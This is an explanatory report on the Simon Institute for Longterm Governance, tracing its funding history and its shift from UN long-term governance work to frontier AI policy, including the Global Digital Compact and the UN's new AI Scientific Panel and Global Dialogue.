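Most of the institute's early fundraising went through EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within effective altruism. The institute submitted six proposals for about $600,000 in total and received $46,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund rejected a separate network-building application without comment. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, found the institute promising but would not recommend it without a longer track record.

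The $46,000 the institute received was far less than it had requested, but close to its funder's average grant. *May-August 2021*, a report by Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, covers one round of grants by the EA Infrastructure Fund, the part of EA Funds that backed the institute. The fund made 42 grants worth $1.7 million in total, or about $40,000 each, and accepted 71% of the applications it considered in full. The institute's six proposals together came to more than a third of the $1.7 million, a budget suited to an established organisation.

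The EA Infrastructure Fund chose to fund a minimal version of the institute and reassess it after March 2022, when there would be more to evaluate. After months of discussion with funders, the institute also accepted a condition that it would seek no other grant above CHF 100,000 (Swiss francs) until then. It made fundraising a lower priority from September 2021. The arrangement let funders test the institute at low cost, but it also made it harder for the institute to build the track record they wanted. The institute argued that it needed the credibility of an organisation to get access to officials, but it looked risky to funders partly because it was an organisation.

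It reported receiving about CHF 144,000, or $156,000, in its first year. The sums it listed add up to more than that:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| EA Funds | about CHF 42,000 ($46,000) |
| Swiss government, for a project on existential risk governance | CHF 50,000 |
| Geneva Science-Policy Interface, for the pandemic exercise | CHF 30,000 |
| Private donors | about CHF 68,000 |
| **Total of the listed sums** | **about CHF 190,000** |

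The institute did not explain the gap of roughly CHF 46,000. It described its grants from the Swiss government and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface as signed agreements, so some of the money may not have arrived by April 2022. Without the Swiss government's CHF 50,000, the total is about CHF 140,000, close to the reported income.

Even the lower figure was above the $113,000 that the founders had given at launch as enough to keep one person working until the end of 2022. Yet by the time of the review Seifert's salary was secure only until June 2022, perhaps because some of the income was tied to particular projects. Stauffer could not leave his university post, and with both jobs he was working about 140% of full-time hours. The institute called funding "by far" its biggest bottleneck and asked for one of three budgets:

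- About CHF 600,000 would let both founders work full-time for two years.
- About CHF 4 million would pay for a team focused on Our Common Agenda until 2025.
- About CHF 8 million would add specialist teams for biosecurity and AI governance.

The largest budget was more than 50 times the first year's income. The institute expected to hire three to five people and then pause to reorganise, rather than grow to that size immediately. Still, the requests were more urgent than its earlier plans. In 2021, Seifert had placed most of the institute's potential impact five to twenty years away and warned that a new organisation cannot act urgently, because established ones first have to see it "stand the test of time". A year later, the institute wanted "surge capacity" for a UN summit it expected in 18 months.

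One reader suggested that an individual grantmaker could guarantee the minimum so that Stauffer could resign before the larger funders decided. Seifert replied that the institute was in touch with one such person, but that about 600,000 was not a trivial amount. He added that Stauffer's salary had allowed him to give up his own previous grant, and also gave him financial security beyond the roughly six months of money he had left.

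## From a broad UN agenda to frontier AI

In April 2022, the Simon Institute planned to spend most of the next two years on the UN report Our Common Agenda. It considered 17 of its 69 proposals directly relevant to longtermist goals. This work was meant to lead up to the Summit of the Future, which the UN then expected to hold in September 2023. The summit took place a year late, and by then the institute had narrowed its work to AI.

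### The route from the UN to national policy

The Simon Institute hoped that agreement among governments on which problems matter would shape national priorities and eventually lead to new or revised treaties. It also expected to find allies in the process, and thought the agenda could be the basis for updating the Sustainable Development Goals in 2030.

Some of the planned work targeted particular UN texts. The institute wanted to brief the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, a group advising Guterres, about existential risk as a problem for all countries and generations. It would also offer advice on how to account for people born after 2100. It planned to help the Secretary-General's office by contributing research to the first Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report and building an alliance of supportive states.

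The rest of the plan was groundwork, which included interviewing officials, collecting statements from the web to track how people talked about the agenda, holding private dinners with the leaders of UN departments and bringing Toby Ord to Geneva. The institute also planned a retreat for longtermist policy groups in January 2023 and three runs of the pandemic exercise.

The alliance of states was probably the most important item, since only governments could adopt the texts. It was also the least developed. The institute did not name any likely members or explain how such a small organisation would recruit them.

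### Does the UN matter enough?

Sempere was the reader who doubted that the UN matters much. He cited New START, the small budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States' reluctance to work through UN structures. He also questioned whether every key risk needs wide international cooperation, and suggested that the world might already be in a decent position if the United States, China and perhaps Britain avoided an AI arms race. He had once tried to find out how governments chose the Sustainable Development Goals and how much the goals affected American aid, but could not answer either question.

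New START is the weakest of these examples. It was negotiated by the two countries whose arsenals it limited, so its history is a poor guide to pandemics, which can start anywhere. The convention's budget is better evidence, because governments that valued the treaty could easily have paid for more staff. His remark about AI mattered most to the institute's later strategy. Only a few countries have companies able to build the most capable systems, so a deal among a few powers is a more plausible alternative to the UN for AI than for most other global risks.

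The institute has answered this objection only briefly. Its review called the UN "a source of symbolism" with some power to set agendas and design policy. On this view, the UN does not need to compel anyone, because its texts give people working on national policy a shared framework to refer to. The claim is modest and believable, but Seifert did not develop it in his reply to Sempere.

The institute's later work suggests that its founders have accepted that a UN process on AI needs the support of the leading powers, and that some of the useful diplomacy happens outside the UN. In 2025, according to its event notice on Luma, the institute was exploring projects to improve mediation between the United States and China alongside its work on a UN scientific panel. Stauffer also co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a 30-author paper by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues on the AI summits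 that governments hold outside the UN.

### What the summit adopted

On 22 September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a nonbinding agreement with 56 actions. The Stimson Center's *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* explains that the pact has two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations.

Two of the ideas the institute cared about survived the negotiations. Future generations received their own declaration, and the opening of the Pact warns of catastrophic and existential risks. Before the summit, *Long-term governance*, by the British foresight organisation School of International Futures (SOIF), had listed existential risks among the key considerations for the Declaration. But "existential risk" was already in Our Common Agenda in 2021, through other people's contacts, so its presence in 2024 does not show that the institute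 had an effect, and at most the institute helped to keep it there.

The adopted texts also fall short of the plan's most ambitious goal, binding law, and they tie the future closely to existing priorities. Our Future Agenda's public summary, *Declaration on Future Generations*, describes a plan to tackle the climate crisis and inequality and to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. Governments can support all of that without changing how they handle unlikely catastrophes.

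The institute's posts on the EA Forum do not include the evaluation it had promised to publish after the summit. The evaluation could have shown which passages the institute tried to change, whom it spoke to and what happened to its proposals. Without it, the best evidence comes from the documents of each process.

### The turn to AI in 2023

Digital Watch says the institute changed its strategy because it recognised AI as one of the most consequential technologies of our time. This explains why the institute would work on AI, but not why it would give up most of its work on other catastrophic risks.

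The Simon Institute's submission to the Global Digital Compact, written in early 2023, gives a more practical explanation. Over the previous six months, the institute had held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with academics, delegates, companies, civil servants and civil society groups. A focus on AI in the Compact emerged from these as an important step. The institute then studied the submissions that other organisations had made by 31 January 2023 and chose to complement them by writing about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been public for only a few months, and the Compact gave governments a reason to discuss such systems.

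AI was not a new interest either, since the largest of the institute's three 2022 budgets had included a team for it.

Still, the focus on frontier AI reversed a position from the first-year review. The institute had preferred to work on general risk governance rather than specific threats because the general approach suited international discussions better and kept the institute from looking partisan. By 2023 diplomats were discussing AI anyway, so fitting in with international discussions was a much weaker reason to avoid the topic. Looking partisan had become a greater concern, since AI is a central part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

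In the submission, the institute also set aside its rule against making its own recommendations, which the founders had adopted out of caution. It kept part of its earlier approach by consulting widely before writing. But the submission describes Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, as "a set of hard-coded rules". The method actually uses written principles to train a model, and the model can still fail to follow them. This small technical mistake illustrates why the institute had wanted to leave proposals to subject experts.

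The third change concerned research. In 2022 the institute had set a sum it would need to raise before building a research team. Its known grants were far below that sum, yet by 2025 it had produced a report on how to structure the UN's new AI bodies. It seems to have dropped the condition, probably because governments were now negotiating institutions and needed designs for them.

### Money after the first year

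The funding crisis described in the review ended within months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists a grant of $381,000 for general support, financed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The EA Forum records a further $820,000 from the Future Fund, which brought the total to about $1.2 million. That was nearly twice the institute's minimum budget of $650,000, but less than a third of the $4.3 million it had wanted for a team working on Our Common Agenda.

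The larger grant became uncertain when FTX, the exchange behind the Future Fund, went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. According to the Forum's page, the institute had already received its grant by July 2022, before the collapse. But bankruptcy administrators can try to recover recent payments, and the Forum's figure is too early to show how much the institute kept. The grant made up about two-thirds of the $1.2 million, so losing it would have removed much of the security that Seifert had reported to Sempere.

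Open Philanthropy made its larger grant in April 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant data. The institute had already narrowed its work to AI by then, so the grant itself cannot have caused the change, though the founders may well have known what funders were interested in. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a further $364,000 in 2024.

Two descriptions of the same Open Philanthropy grant show how the institute's public identity changed. Open Philanthropy described the institute as an organisation that reduces global catastrophic risks and promotes "agency for present and future generations". The newer description, from Open Philanthropy's main funding partner, Good Ventures, calls it a think tank working on international cooperation to govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. This description doesn't mention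 future generations, although the institute's name still includes "longterm", which the founders chose to keep the organisation from drifting.

### The disaster-risk studies

The institute's clearest contribution to a UN document dates from when it was changing direction. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note published by UNDRR, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which known hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. Stauffer is the first of the note's seven authors and Seifert the last, and the institute paid for the literature review and the survey.

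The authors started from a list of 302 hazards that UNDRR and the International Science Council had defined. They surveyed specialists in groups linked to UNDRR, used 254 of the responses, and consulted experts online before and after the survey. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population or changes humanity's future course, but from which humanity can recover. By comparison, COVID-19 killed about 0.1%.

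Ten hazards on the list could escalate that far, including deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons and international armed conflict. The authors added climate change and AI as processes that can create or worsen other hazards. AI-related hazards did not seem to be on the original list, and the authors suggested that their findings could inform an update.

The note also helps answer Sempere's question about what would come of the interest that UNDRR and the International Science Council expressed after the 2021 workshop with Cambridge. Two years later, staff from both organisations and the Cambridge centre wrote the note with the institute, and UNDRR and the Council then commissioned a follow-up review. The interest did lead to further work, though this does not prove that the workshop was the cause.

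The institute's part in an earlier study is harder to confirm. Digital Watch credits it with delivering the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change, a 61-page study of biotechnology and AI. The report contributed to the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on disaster risk for 2015 to 2030. But UNDRR's page for *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) lists only UNDRR as the source.

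Both studies presented existential risk and AI to disaster-risk officials under a UN agency's name, which is an achievement for a small think tank. But agencies can publish studies without governments' agreement, and neither study committed any state to act.

### The Global Digital Compact

In its 2023 submission, the institute made four main proposals:

- The UN should build its own AI expertise, with scholarships for specialists from poorer countries and staff to forecast what AI will be able to do.
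- An international forum should coordinate the organisations that audit advanced AI systems, much as regulators already cooperate through the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- Governments and companies should share reports of AI incidents in a common format, and whistleblowers should have legal rights.
- Standards bodies should develop safety standards that work across different legal systems.

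The institute was optimistic in calling audits a "win-win" on the grounds that companies are eager to prove they can be trusted. Companies may welcome an audit they expect to pass, but they have less reason to support one that could delay a product.

The institute also responded to the negotiating drafts in 2024. An EA Forum user summarised its seven-page response to the first draft in SebastianSchmidt (2024), *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. The institute welcomed the draft's ambition, including its proposals for four new bodies or mechanisms. But it wanted governments to distinguish advanced AI from narrower systems, so that they could control advanced AI without limiting access to the rest. It also asked for red lines (thresholds beyond which risks would be unacceptable), recognition of the Global South's contributions to the AI supply chain, and clarity on where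 and how countries would make decisions about AI.

Little in the adopted Compact can be traced to these requests. It calls for AI standards that work across borders, as the institute had proposed, but that idea was already common in AI policy. The Compact sets no red lines. The institute's four proposals in 2023 did not include the two AI bodies the Compact led to, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, also recommended a panel and a dialogue.

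The institute may still have had an effect, since a private conversation could have changed a phrase and diplomats seldom record whose comment persuaded them. But hundreds of others, including China and Microsoft, also submitted contributions to the Compact, so a passage that resembles the institute's advice could have come from many sources.

### Training diplomats and designing the new bodies

The institute's courses and briefings for missions in Geneva and New York came closest to the training its founders had planned in 2021. Digital Watch also lists live demonstrations of AI systems, sessions on governing computing power and on sharing AI's benefits, and individual advice to officials. In September 2023 the institute ran a foresight workshop on new technologies with the UN Futures Lab network.

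This kind of work is unlikely to show up in UN texts, and the profile gives no attendance figures or evidence of what diplomats learned. One format, workshops, does have a plausible link to a result. The institute ran them during 2025 to support negotiations on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so at least some of its training reached people when they could use it.

The institute also advised on the design of both bodies. Until September 2025, it prioritized a panel that could quickly build consensus about new AI capabilities and risks, and that both the United States and China would support. The Panel that governments created has 40 experts and reports every year, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*. The IPCC, the UN-backed climate panel, takes six to seven years per assessment. The annual schedule fits the institute's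 wish for speed, though it would also have suited almost anyone who had followed AI since 2022.

The hardest argument was about the Panel's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. An outside group could offer compromises, but governments had to settle the dispute.

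Others outside the negotiations also gave advice. For example, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, built on the negotiators' draft of 19 March 2025 to suggest its own design. Showing that the institute changed the outcome would require finding a feature that it proposed first and that negotiators then adopted. Its general aims for the Panel were too widely shared to show its influence.

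### The two bodies in 2026

The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026 (UN News, 2026). According to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, the Panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI. It presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. The German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung counted about 4,000 participants from more than 170 countries (*Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

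The United Nations (2026) describes the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, so the institute's question about where countries would make decisions on AI remains open. The support the institute hopes for from both leading powers also looks uncertain, since Brookings found a widening divide between the United States and China that summer and reported that China wants to build an alternative structure for AI governance. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, told UN News that the UN could provide the multilateral solution AI requires, but asked whether its member states would act.

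Digital Watch's account of the institute's work ends a year earlier, in 2025, when the institute was still recommending designs for the Panel and the Dialogue.
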